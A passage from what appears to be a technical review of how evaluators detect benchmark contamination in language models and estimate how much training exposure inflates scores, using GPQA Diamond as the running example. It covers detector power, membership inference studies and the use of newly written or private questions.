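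In the eight combinations with an estimate of how many texts the test really needed, the formula typically gave about 59% of that number. If GPQA Diamond had the same shortfall, the detectable fraction would rise to about 64% for an AUC of 0.60 and 31% for an AUC of 0.70, and no exposed fraction would be detectable with an AUC of 0.55. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the formula gave only 14 to 72 texts in those combinations, and its bell-curve approximation is least accurate with so few. The error may be smaller with GPQA Diamond's 198 questions.

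The error came mainly from converting the measured efficacy into a number of texts. The efficacy itself stayed fairly stable between the texts used for calibration and those used for the audit. Shihab and colleagues got better results by simulation. They drew scores from the seen and clean controls, mixed them in the chosen proportion, ran the actual test many times and counted how often it gave a positive result. The sample sizes they chose this way gave 79% to 92% power in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, simulated power never reached 80%, so the method produced no sample size. The formula had produced a sample size of 22 texts there, which gave 1% power. An evaluator who has both kinds of control should therefore simulate the audit and use the formula only for a first estimate.

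### From power to probability

To estimate from a test result how likely it is that the model was contaminated, the evaluator also needs a prior, the probability of contamination before the test. This section uses a prior of 60%, which is a judgement rather than a measurement, because GPQA had been public for years when the model came out and at least one other model from 2026 can recite a third of it.

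If 600 of 1,000 models in this position are contaminated, a test with a 5% false alarm rate and 30% power would give negative results for 420 of them and for 380 of the 400 clean models. Of those 800 negative results, about 53% would come from contaminated models, so a negative result lowers the probability of contamination from 60% to about 53%.

With 90% power, the test misses only 60 contaminated models. Of the 440 negatives, about 14% are then wrong.

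A single detector can have both of these powers on the same benchmark. With an AUC of 0.70, the test has 30% power if the model trained on about 21 Diamond questions and 90% if it trained on about 56. Asking only whether the model is contaminated or clean is therefore too coarse. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 40% probability that the model is clean, 30% that it trained on 20 questions, and 30% that it trained on all of them. A negative result from this detector lowers the probability that it trained on all of them to nearly zero, but raises the probability that it trained on 20 to about 36% and the probability that it is clean to about 64%.

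Somebody who starts from a different prior will end up elsewhere. It helps to work with odds, the probability of contamination divided by the probability of its absence. A negative result multiplies the odds by

(1 − power) / (1 − false alarm rate)

For the 30% test, this factor is 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. It lowers a probability of 60% (odds of 1.5) to 53% (odds of 1.1). If the evaluator reports the test's power and false alarm rate, readers can apply the factor to their own prior.

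### Several negatives

Evaluators often run several detectors. They can apply the factor once for each only if the detectors' errors are independent. In that case, five negatives from tests with 30% power would lower the probability from 60% to 25%.

Perplexity is calculated from loss, so the two always rank texts in the same order. If a test based on this ranking finds no contamination using loss, it will also find none using perplexity, whether or not the model is contaminated, so the second negative result adds no information.

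Less extreme cases need a conditional calculation. Suppose that a test with 30% power has come back negative. A related test then misses 95% of the contaminated models that the first one missed and clears 99% of the clean models that the first one cleared (both figures are invented). A second negative multiplies the odds of contamination by 0.95/0.99, or 0.96, so the probability falls from 53% to 51%. An independent test would have lowered it to 45%.

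Loss, the zlib ratio, Min-K% and Min-K%++ all start from the same token probabilities, and there is good evidence that when one misses exposure, the others tend to miss it too. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, studied models that forecast series of numbers, such as daily rainfall. They matched 299 stretches of rain-gauge records, value by value, against the published training files of a model family called Chronos. Four loss-based scores had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.50 on these records, which is about chance level. All four could distinguish unseen records from exact copies that the researchers had planted in further training. But the planted copies became detectable only after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model, and in one model they were still undetectable after 320. The researchers estimated that the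 original training had exposed Chronos to each day of the rain records about once. The four negatives had a common cause, so a fifth detector of the same kind would probably have failed too.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for language models. The researchers repeated the last pretraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open-data model, and replaced a tiny part of the data with their own documents. They had 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document from each pair to include. The original OLMo run, which used otherwise identical data, showed what the model would have been like without these documents.

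For documents that were new to the model and that it was trained on once, the inserted document's predictability rose more than its partner's in 85% of pairs, so training had clearly left a trace. Without the original run for comparison, however, the AUC was 0.52 for both loss and the zlib ratio, 0.53 for Min-K% and 0.56 for Min-K%++. An evaluator with only the finished model could have gotten four negative results on data that the model had certainly been trained on.

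Detectors are more useful together when they work differently. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' accuracy on original benchmark questions with their accuracy on paraphrases. The comparison flagged most of the models fine-tuned on the original test questions, but none of the eight fine-tuned on the paraphrases, because those models had memorised the wording meant to serve as the clean reference. Comparing accuracy on the paraphrases with accuracy on newly written equivalent questions did produce a large signal in those eight.

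Two negative results may concern different routes by which the questions could have reached the model. If an order test finds nothing, the training data is less likely to have included a complete copy of the file in its original order, but the probability that the questions appeared in reinforcement learning barely changes. Multiplying the factors for the two results would treat evidence about one route as evidence about all of them.

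### Measuring efficacy without the training data

All of these calculations require the detector's efficacy on the model in question, and measuring that requires control texts known to have been in the model's training data. When the developer has not published that data, outsiders rarely have such texts that resemble benchmark questions. Using an efficacy figure from an older open-data model is risky, because the Wikipedia control failed in three stronger models.

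Open weights allow another approach, which is to contaminate a copy of the model on purpose.

1. The evaluator obtains new questions that match GPQA in subject, difficulty, length and format, and that nobody has published.
2. A random draw splits them into two halves.
3. The evaluator continues training a copy of the model on one half, mixed with ordinary text. The questions appear in the suspected form, for example exact, reworded or in German, and a chosen number of times.
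4. The detector scores both halves, and the evaluator calculates the efficacy from the scores.
5. The evaluator simulates audits of 198 questions with different exposed fractions and records the power for each.

The random split makes the halves comparable, so differences in topic or style can't be mistaken for memorization. The new questions should also match GPQA itself, which is harder to achieve. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) sets a strict standard: someone who reads only the text should do no better than chance at telling which set a question came from. Braun observes that most benchmarks have no second set of questions that matches them this closely.

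Small sets also make the efficacy estimate imprecise. With 100 questions in each half, the 95% interval around a measured efficacy of 0.36 runs from about 0.08 to 0.64. For GPQA Diamond, the smallest detectable fraction could then be as low as 28% of the questions, or contamination could be undetectable even if it affected all of them.

A more basic difficulty is that the copy has only just seen the questions, whereas the real model may have seen them trillions of tokens earlier. According to *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), texts seen late in training tend to be easier to identify than those seen early. Banaei and colleagues followed the trace of individual documents through a training stage of almost 24,000 updates. The trace kept 68% of its peak strength after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19%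 after 12,000 to 16,000.

Whether recent exposure leaves the stronger trace, though, depends largely on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. In the OLMo run, the learning rate fell steadily to zero. Early documents had a large effect that later training mostly erased, while late documents had a small effect that lasted, so the two were about equally detectable in the finished model. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) also reports differences between learning rate schedules. With a constant learning rate, the most recent examples were the easiest to identify. When the learning rate rose and then fell, identifiability peaked partway through training and dropped sharply towards the end.

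An evaluator who fine-tunes a copy at a high, constant learning rate and tests it immediately is therefore measuring close to the best case for detection. It would be more realistic to continue training on ordinary text while lowering the learning rate before running the detector. Nobody outside the developer is likely to repeat trillions of tokens of training, so some difference from the developer's training run will remain.

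The number of copies also matters. Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers up to 32 times and found that the average effect grew almost exactly in proportion. A calibration with eight copies of each question would therefore greatly overstate the power to detect a single exposure.

Post-training may weaken the trace further. In the OLMo experiment, 89% of the average effect remained after full post-training, but individual documents became harder to identify, and the AUC with the original run as a reference fell from 0.77 to 0.70. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) concludes that more reinforcement learning makes earlier contamination harder to detect. If the suspected exposure happened before post-training, the copy should also go through some post-training.

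The calibration must use only what the evaluator will have in the audit. The evaluator could compare the exposed copy with the original weights, or with a second copy trained on the same ordinary text without the questions. Either comparison would make the detector look better than it is, because the evaluator has no such model for the real audit. In the OLMo experiment, the best score without any reference model had an AUC of 0.57. Comparing loss with the checkpoint from before the training stage gave 0.60, and comparing it with the original run, which went through the same stage without the inserted documents, gave 0.77. If those AUCs carried over to GPQA Diamond, the smallest detectable fractions would be about three quarters, a half and a sixth of the questions, respectively.

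This result is best read as an upper estimate of the detector's power. If the detector cannot separate the two halves immediately after several exposures, a negative on the real benchmark means very little. If it can, that shows only that it works under favourable conditions. Braun makes a related criticism of an earlier detector that was trained on a fine-tuned copy and then applied to the original model. Its use relied on the untested assumption that fine-tuning and pretraining leave the same kind of trace.

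### A lower bound of zero

Shihab and colleagues also offer a more cautious statistic, a lower bound on α. It takes scores between 0 and 1 and gives the minimum exposure needed to explain the audit's average.

lower bound = (audit mean − clean mean − sampling margins) / (seen mean − clean mean + sampling margins)

A negative result counts as zero. With at least 95% probability, the bound is no higher than the true exposed fraction. This holds for any bounded score, even a poor one, as long as the evaluator chose the score in advance and the controls match.

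The bound is a lower limit on α, the share of the questions that the model trained on. A bound of 15% is evidence that the model trained on at least 15% of them. A bound of zero doesn't rule out any amount of exposure, because α is at least zero for every model.

A zero is also the most likely result for a benchmark of ordinary size. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, which gives the audit mean alone a sampling margin of 0.11. In the experiments, the gap between the seen and clean means ranged from 0.11 to 0.26. Even with unlimited controls and the largest gap, the bound would usually be zero unless the model had trained on more than 42% of GPQA Diamond. With the smallest gap, it would usually be zero even if the model had trained on practically all of it. Shihab and colleagues never obtained a bound above zero in their own audits of 512 items. They estimate that certifying an exposed fraction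 of 10% to 20% would take thousands or tens of thousands of items in each group.

After a negative result, an *upper* limit would be more useful. If the efficacy is right and the audit mean equals the clean mean, the ordinary one-sided 95% limit is 1.645/(e√m). For GPQA Diamond, that is 16% at an AUC of 0.70 and 33% at an AUC of 0.60. If the calibration overestimated the efficacy, the limit will be too low.

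### Why positives are different

The reliability of a positive result depends mostly on the false alarm rate. Of the 1,000 models above, the test with 30% power flags 180 contaminated models and 20 clean ones, so 90% of its positives are correct. A test whose negatives are nearly worthless can therefore still give strong positives. But if the false alarm rate is really 30%, the test flags 120 clean models instead of 20, and a positive leaves the probability of contamination at 60%, where it started.

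Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, consider copyright disputes in which an author wants to convince a judge, and argue that nobody can establish the false alarm rate for a large commercial model. Membership inference means inferring from a model's behaviour whether it trained on given data. The false alarm rate is the probability that the test would flag a model trained in the same way but without the text. Measuring it directly would require training that model, probably many times. Outsiders lack the data and the training recipe, and the cost would be prohibitive anyway.

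Each of the usual comparison sets has a flaw. Texts written after the model's release are certainly unseen, but they differ from older texts in subject and style. Texts from just before and just after the training cutoff are more alike, but the developer may have collected that source long before the stated cutoff, in which case the test compares two unseen sets and has no power. This comparison also can't help with older texts, which would include GPQA.

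Maini and colleagues built dataset inference around unpublished drafts, which avoid the problem of dates. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text changes the rest of the web. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, and a developer then removed every word of her books from the training data. The model would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than an unused name from the same list, because reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles mention him. A test would then wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the books.

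This last objection has less force for benchmarks. A judge has to know whether the developer used the book itself, but an evaluator needs to know whether the score is still valid, and a forum thread that works through a GPQA question contaminates the benchmark even if the original file was not in the data. The objection about mismatched comparison texts applies in full, and the experiments support it. Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 arXiv papers that the model had never seen with unseen posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. In more than 99.9% of trials, the test wrongly indicated that the model had been trained on the papers. Training on other arXiv papers had made all arXiv papers more predictable, and this effect was nearly twice as large as the effect of training on a particular paper. Training on other graduate-level science questions could do the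 same for GPQA.

Paraphrases can mislead in a similar way. Xiao and Cheng found that clean models scored about 21 points higher on the original questions of HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, than on the paraphrases. Deliberately contaminated models showed the same gap. Paraphrasing had made the questions harder. Without a clean model for comparison, every model would have appeared contaminated.

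A small p-value doesn't remove these doubts, because its calculation assumes that the comparison is valid. In one audit, Braun obtained p = 0.0075 after correcting for differences between the two sets of texts. The correction was an estimate, and when Braun allowed for its uncertainty, the p-value rose to 0.0745. Running many detectors also makes a false positive more likely. With five independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, a clean model has a 23% chance of at least one positive.

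Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. Two of them, random markers and statistical watermarks, require preparation before publication. For example, a benchmark's creators might hide a random nine-digit number in the file. An evaluator can later rank all the numbers they could have drawn by the probability the model gives each. If the model was never exposed to the file, the real number has at most a 1% chance of ranking in the top 1%, because the creators drew it at random and nobody else had a reason to write about it. The order test's guarantee works in much the same way, provided that the creators shuffled the questions before publishing them.

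The remaining kind, verbatim extraction, needs no preparation. If a short prompt leads a model to write out a long, unpredictable text word for word, chance is not a plausible explanation. In one clear case, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 155 GPQA questions with their options and answers, which gives a degree of certainty that no loss-based score could have matched.

A positive result for a single question needs particular caution. Banaei and colleagues could identify only 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once, using the original OLMo run as a reference and a false alarm rate of 1%. At those rates, 79% of the flagged documents would have been in the training data if half of the pool was, but only 17% if 5% of the pool was. Removing the flagged questions from GPQA Diamond before scoring the model would therefore leave in most of the questions it had seen and might remove many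 it had not.

### Statements that a negative result supports

Suppose the evaluator has calibrated a detector on a copy of the model, using exact copies of new questions, and has found an AUC of 0.70. The audit of GPQA Diamond is negative. These statements would be justified, as long as the evaluator also describes the calibration:

- The test found no evidence that the model had trained on exact copies of the questions.
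- If the model had trained on about a quarter of the questions or more, in the form and number of copies used for calibration, the test would probably have reported it.
- Exposure of the whole benchmark in that form is very unlikely.
- With a prior of 60%, and assuming that any exposure was limited to about 20 questions, the probability of contamination is now about 53%.

If the detector had not separated the seen and unseen halves in the calibration, the evaluator could say only that the audit was uninformative.

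The same negative result would not justify any of these:

- The model did not train on GPQA.
- The model trained on fewer than 24% of the questions. (At exactly that fraction, the test would still miss one model in five, and more if the calibration was too favourable.)
- The model did not meet the questions in reworded or translated form, in reinforcement learning, or through another model's answers.
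- Several related detectors also found nothing, so the model is almost certainly clean.
- The lower bound on α is zero, so the exposed fraction is zero or close to it.
- A particular question was not in the training data.
- The developer's decontamination worked.
- The score is free of inflation.

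## Estimating how much exposure would raise the score

A negative audit can put an upper limit on how many benchmark questions a model is likely to have trained on, but it doesn't measure how much that exposure inflated the score. Inflation is the model's score minus the score it would have had without the exposure. Shihab and colleagues note that this differs from the fraction of questions the model was exposed to, because exposure to a question does not always change the model's answer.

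A simple identity links the two. Suppose a model trained on k of a benchmark's m questions, and training on question i raised its probability of a correct answer by gᵢ. Adding up the gains and dividing by m gives

inflation = (sum of gᵢ over the k exposed questions) / m = (k/m) × (average gᵢ) = α × g

If a model trained on 50 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions and gained 20 points on each, its score rose by about 5 points.

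The identity assumes that training on some questions does not change the answers to others. *Hubble* (2025), which studied models with benchmark items planted in their training data, gives this some support. On most benchmarks, the models did no better on items left out of training, and on WinoGrande they did worse. If exposure helps with other questions, the identity needs a second term, (1 − α) times the average gain on those questions.

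The estimate for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which recited 34.6% of GPQA's main set, depends heavily on g. The model answered 76% of the recited questions correctly and 50% of the rest. If it would otherwise have scored 50% on the recited questions too, g is 26 points and the inflation is 9 points, so removing it would lower the model's overall score from 59% to 50%. Qin and colleagues use a harsher correction in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. Their Anti-Hack score counts every recited question as wrong, which would lower the GPQA score to 33%. This correction is accurate only if the model could not have answered any of the recited questions unaided, so the 26-point drop from 59% is the most that exposure to those questions could have added.

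### Measuring the gain directly

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, avoided comparing questions of different difficulty by testing the same tasks with and without exposure.

Singh generated 2,048 families of small programming tasks, half using SQLite databases and half using Python. In one type of Python task, a function must return the records whose value is at least some threshold. The prompt gives the model four candidate thresholds (3, 5, 7 and 9) and a key that identifies the task. A private list pairs each key with one of the four thresholds, and nothing in the task reveals which. The model picks a threshold, and a program inserts it into a prewritten function and checks the output against hidden test data. Singh kept only families in which one candidate passed every test and each of the others failed at least a quarter of them.

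The experiment then ran as follows for each model and domain.

1. Singh split the 1,024 families into two balanced halves, A and B.
2. One adapter trained on the key-value pairs for half A, and another on those for half B. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that training adjusts while the model's own parameters stay fixed.
3. The model answered every task 16 times with each adapter.
4. For each family, Singh subtracted the accuracy with the unexposed adapter from the accuracy with the exposed one.

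Both adapters also trained on equal amounts of unrelated text, so the gain can't come from extra training in general. The table gives results for Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. The first two columns of numbers are percentages and the rest are percentage points.

| Model and domain | Unexposed | Exposed | Gain | Gain after paraphrase | Gain after structural change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQLite | 24.83 | 28.05 | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
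| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65 | 31.85 | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQLite | 25.01 | 35.67 | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98 | 29.24 | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

All twelve gains have 95% intervals above zero. They are measured per exposed item, so they correspond to g. Each adapter trained on half of the families, so by the identity its score on the full set rose by roughly half as much, or about 1.6 to 5.3 points.

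The structural change renamed the database tables and columns, or the fields of the Python records. The gains remained, but every version kept the original key, which the model could still use to recall the memorised value. A reworded GPQA question may contain no identifier like that key.

These numbers are hard to apply to real training. The private facts are artificial, so even a capable model cannot work them out, and unexposed accuracy stayed at the 25% expected from guessing. A capable model can work out many GPQA answers, so exposure would raise its score less. Singh also repeated each record 32 times, in two formats, and tested the models with no further training. A GPQA question on the web might appear only once, trillions of tokens before training ends.

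Singh ran the adapters at only 28% to 44% of full strength, and full strength would probably have produced larger gains. Each half had only one adapter per model and domain, so the intervals leave out the variation between training runs. LeakScale is strong evidence that exposure can inflate scores, but an evaluator can't use its 3 to 11 points as the value of g for another benchmark.

### Copies, model size and answer length

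Experiments that plant benchmark questions in pretraining data come closer to the usual case. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on web text with questions from seven benchmarks mixed in at random. They left 10,000 questions out of the training data for comparison. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, known as the "Chinchilla" amount after the model that popularised it. The table shows accuracy in per cent by the number of copies of each question in the training data.

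| Parameters | Held back | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four copies added 6 to 16 points, and twelve added 15 to 32. Bordt and colleagues infer from the 774-million-parameter model that a single copy could add up to 3 points, although one copy of 10,000 questions would be only about 0.003% of that model's training text.

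Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found a very different curve for questions that require a written solution. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text plus between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. With up to 10 copies, scores stayed near those of models trained on no copies. With around 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of all training tokens, far more than an accidental leak would contribute to a modern training set.

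The type of answer probably explains much of the difference. Bordt and colleagues scored each question by which of several given answers the model gave the highest probability, so a slight change in probability could change the result. A model reciting a MATH solution has to get a long series of tokens right. If it had a 99% chance of getting each one right, it would complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time.

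Schaeffer and colleagues found that memorised text becomes easier to predict as the recitation goes on. They approximate the loss at token t as

loss at token t ≈ E + A × t^(−b)

If E is above zero, the chance of reciting the whole solution falls exponentially with its length. If E is close to zero and b is at most 1, the chance still falls towards zero, but more slowly. If b is above 1, the probability of each correct next token approaches 1 quickly enough that the model has a fair chance of reciting even a very long solution in full.

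Randomness in the output makes recitation harder. It is usually set by temperature, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable token. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved scores at low doses and cut them by a factor of up to 40 at high doses. In the largest model trained on 316 copies, the same change cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

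Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but even the largest was far too small to solve MATH problems it hadn't seen. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to practically zero, about the same as the clean models' scores. The experiment therefore can't show how memory and real ability combine in a strong model.

GPQA falls between these cases. Each answer is one of four options and takes little memory to store, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before choosing.

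### What later training does to the gain

Most of these models trained on little text for their size. In another experiment, Bordt and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter model on 15 times the Chinchilla amount and inserted the questions only between the first and second multiples. One multiple later, accuracy was still higher on the inserted questions at every number of repetitions tested. After five multiples, even questions inserted 144 times had no measurable advantage. The later text had to be new for the effect to disappear, because some of the effect on the loss remained when the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens.

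OLMo-7B showed a similar pattern. Training on four copies of four benchmarks raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining pretraining, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

Soofi S trained on over 40 times the Chinchilla amount, so any GPQA questions seen early in training might well have had no effect by the end. But its GPQA copies came in the later part of pretraining, leaving less time for the gain to fade.

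Later studies partly confirm these results. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found strong forgetting, but the questions inserted 144 times kept a statistically significant advantage after five multiples. The paper tentatively attributes this to those questions being easier. In *Hubble*, models trained on 100 billion tokens scored higher on three benchmarks with a single copy in their training data.

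A score gain from contamination that fades during pretraining can return after post-training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of four models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. They put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test questions into the first 2 billion of 25 billion tokens. The contaminated models' advantage over clean models rose sharply and then shrank to almost nothing. They then post-trained both sets of models the same way, using only legitimate training questions, and the gap grew back to 2 to 4 points in nearly every case.

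After fine-tuning on example answers, the advantage appeared only on the contaminated benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, a smaller advantage also appeared on related benchmarks that had not leaked, so some of that gain may be real ability. The individual gaps are uncertain. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions, the margin of error for a difference between two models is nearly 4 points. The consistent direction of the gaps is better evidence than any one of them. An evaluator who finds no inflation in a base model therefore can't assume there is none in its post-trained version.

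Exposure during post-training has even less time to fade. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* reports that fine-tuning on benchmark questions raised scores across six benchmarks, including GPQA, by an average of 8.82 points more than clean fine-tuning did. Using the questions in a short run of reinforcement learning made no significant difference. In their comparison of original questions with paraphrases, Xiao and Cheng found that 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models scored 6 points higher than a clean model after one pass through the test questions and 19 points higher in the standard condition.

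### The inflation that a negative leaves open

With a detector AUC of 0.60, a negative audit of GPQA Diamond cannot rule out exposure of up to about 49% of the questions. That much exposure would inflate the score by 4.9 points if the gain per exposed question were 10 points, and by 14.7 if it were 30. A 10-point gain is close to the largest in LeakScale and to the effect of four copies in Bordt and colleagues' 350-million-parameter model. A 30-point gain is close to the effect of twelve copies in their two largest models. The table also includes their rough figure of 3 points for a single copy.

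| Detector AUC | Exposure left open | Inflation if g = 3 | Inflation if g = 10 | Inflation if g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 24% | 0.7 points | 2.4 points | 7.2 points |
| 0.60 | 49% | 1.5 points | 4.9 points | 14.7 points |
| 0.55 | 99% | 3.0 points | 9.9 points | 29.7 points |

These figures assume 80% power, so they are not strict limits. The last column may also be too pessimistic. More copies of a question raise the gain but also make exposure easier to detect, so a detector with an AUC of 0.60 for single copies should do better against twelve. Exposure can be harder to detect when training affects only the answers, because the score may rise without any trace in the loss.

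An evaluator can deal with this by measuring both quantities in the same experiment. If they have already trained a copy of the model on half of a set of new questions to calibrate the detector, they can also have the copy answer both halves. The difference in accuracy between the halves is an estimate of g for the dose and form of exposure used in that training. With 100 questions in each half, the margin of error could be as large as 14 points.

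The reported score sets another limit. Suppose the model answers every exposed question correctly and the exposed questions are as hard as the others. If it would have scored p without exposure, its reported score is S = α + (1 − α)p. Solving for p and subtracting it from S gives

largest inflation = α(1 − S) / (1 − α)

With 49% exposure, the inflation is about 29 points for a reported score of 70% and about 10 points for a reported score of 90%. It could be larger if the leaked questions were the ones the model found hardest.

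Developers could measure inflation much better than outsiders can. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes that they insert some test items into the training data at known rates and use them to learn how memorisation affects the score. They could then subtract the estimated gain from the score on the rest of the benchmark. The paper simulates this with the Hubble models on test sets of 500 items, 30% of them contaminated. Someone evaluating a finished model with undisclosed training data can't add such items.

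### When inflation would change a ranking

Correcting for inflation erases a model's lead only if its score is inflated more than the other model's, by more than the gap between their reported scores. Suppose one model scores 84% on GPQA Diamond and another, known to be clean, scores 76%. Subtracting 5 points of inflation would leave the first model ahead at 79%, but subtracting 15 would put it behind at 69%.

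If both models trained on the same leaked questions, much of the inflation cancels out when their scores are compared. The exposure may still narrow the gap, because the weaker model has more wrong answers to correct. In the extreme case where both models answer every exposed question correctly, 49% exposure would cut a real lead of 10 points to about 5 without changing the order.

Xiao and Cheng found that contamination had hardly changed the order of 47 older public models, including versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. They ranked the models on the original questions of four benchmarks and again on paraphrases. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method can detect large shifts, since one deliberately contaminated model fell 17 places on GSM8K when they switched to paraphrases.

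One simulation added a gain to half of the models on half of the questions. The ranking changed noticeably only when the gain reached about 16 points. By the identity, a gain of that size on half of the questions inflates a model's score by 8 points. But a correlation across 47 models of very different ability is weak evidence about the order of two models a few points apart.

Leakage may also vary more among newer models. Across the 20 benchmarks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had the highest average of four base models, at 85.2. Giving no credit for recited questions lowered its average to 68.6, the lowest of the four, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base lost 1.3.

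Giving no credit for these questions overstates how much they inflated the scores, so the true order depends on what share of the credit came from exposure. If that share was the same for all four models, ERNIE would lose first place at about 35% and fall to last at about 48%. The rough estimate for GPQA is 9 points of inflation out of a possible 26, or 34%, which is almost exactly where ERNIE would lose its lead.

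## Testing the model on new and altered questions

If an evaluator can't tell how much exposure raised a model's score on GPQA Diamond, they can test the same ability with questions the model has not seen. A similar score on those would suggest that any exposure did little to raise the GPQA Diamond score. The evaluator can write questions after the model's release, use a set that its owners keep private, or alter the old questions. They need enough questions for a precise comparison and a way to tell whether the two sets are equally hard.

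### Questions written after the release

A model can't have been trained on questions written after its release, so the release date is a safe dividing line even if the developer states no training cutoff. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot in the sources it examined. A stated cutoff can also be long before the release. *Vibenix* (2026), a paper on software packaging, lists a knowledge cutoff of 1 June 2024 for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which came out on 5 August 2025. Its post-training data could date from any of the 14 months in between.

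Fixed weights make the release date more useful. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics competitions within days of each event. They note that a company could in theory update a model behind a commercial service even in that time, though they think it unlikely. An evaluator can test an open-weight model later because the downloaded file never changes. Questions written after the file's release cannot have been in its training data, and more of them become available over time.

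If someone trains a model further, the new weights have a later date. *Seirênes* (2026) reports that its reinforcement learning method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on AIME 2026 from 5.3 to 17.8. The original weights date from September 2024, so they can't have been trained on those problems, but an evaluator would still have to check the data used in the further training.

MathArena has since grown into a platform for research mathematics, which Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Benchmarks*. One of its benchmarks, ArXivMath, normally gets a new edition every month. A language model reads recent mathematics papers and turns suitable results into questions with one exact answer, and a person reviews them. An edition costs about $100 in model calls and a day of a reviewer's time. The models can use Python but not the internet, because anyone with a search engine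 could find the source papers. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (closed) | 96.5 | 91.5 | 90.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 64.9 | 64.2 | 45.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 (open-weight) | 43.9 | 45.3 | 38.3 |

The platform retires each edition after three months, but an evaluator with a fixed open-weight model can keep using every edition newer than the model. Dekoninck and colleagues report that scores on editions from before and after a model's release are "almost always very consistent", and they attribute this to their frequent updates. The result is therefore weak evidence about a benchmark as old as GPQA.

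A regularly updated benchmark may have no clean questions for a recent model. LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems and labels each with its release date. Version 6, which *USA* uses, has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025, so all of them predate a model released in 2026.

New questions may also resemble older ones. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for earlier versions of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and found eight in a similar form. They found one for HMMT 2025, a harder student competition. Most were easy problems that didn't affect the overall results, but someone writing new GPQA questions should run a similar search.

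### Private test sets

A private test set can be older than the model and still be clean if nobody has leaked it. Open weights help keep the questions private because evaluators can run the model on their own computers without showing the questions to anyone. If they sent the questions to a commercial service instead, its operator would receive them and could train on them later.

Outsiders can't check the questions in a private test set or repeat the test. Balunovic and colleagues also point out that owners may give only some organisations access, and that such sets are expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in many subjects, needed a prize pool of $500,000 to attract contributors.

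It may seem that private benchmarks should also stay useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at ICML, a machine learning conference. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models. For each of 60 benchmarks, they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / (standard error of the difference)

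The index is close to 1 when the five scores differ little compared with the uncertainty. The standard error uses the square root of the number of questions (about 14 for GPQA Diamond) instead of the number itself, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. If the best model scored 90% and the fifth 87% on GPQA Diamond, R would be 0.25 and the index 0.94.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Saturation did not differ meaningfully between public and private benchmarks, so Akhtar and colleagues advise against relying on secrecy to keep a benchmark useful.

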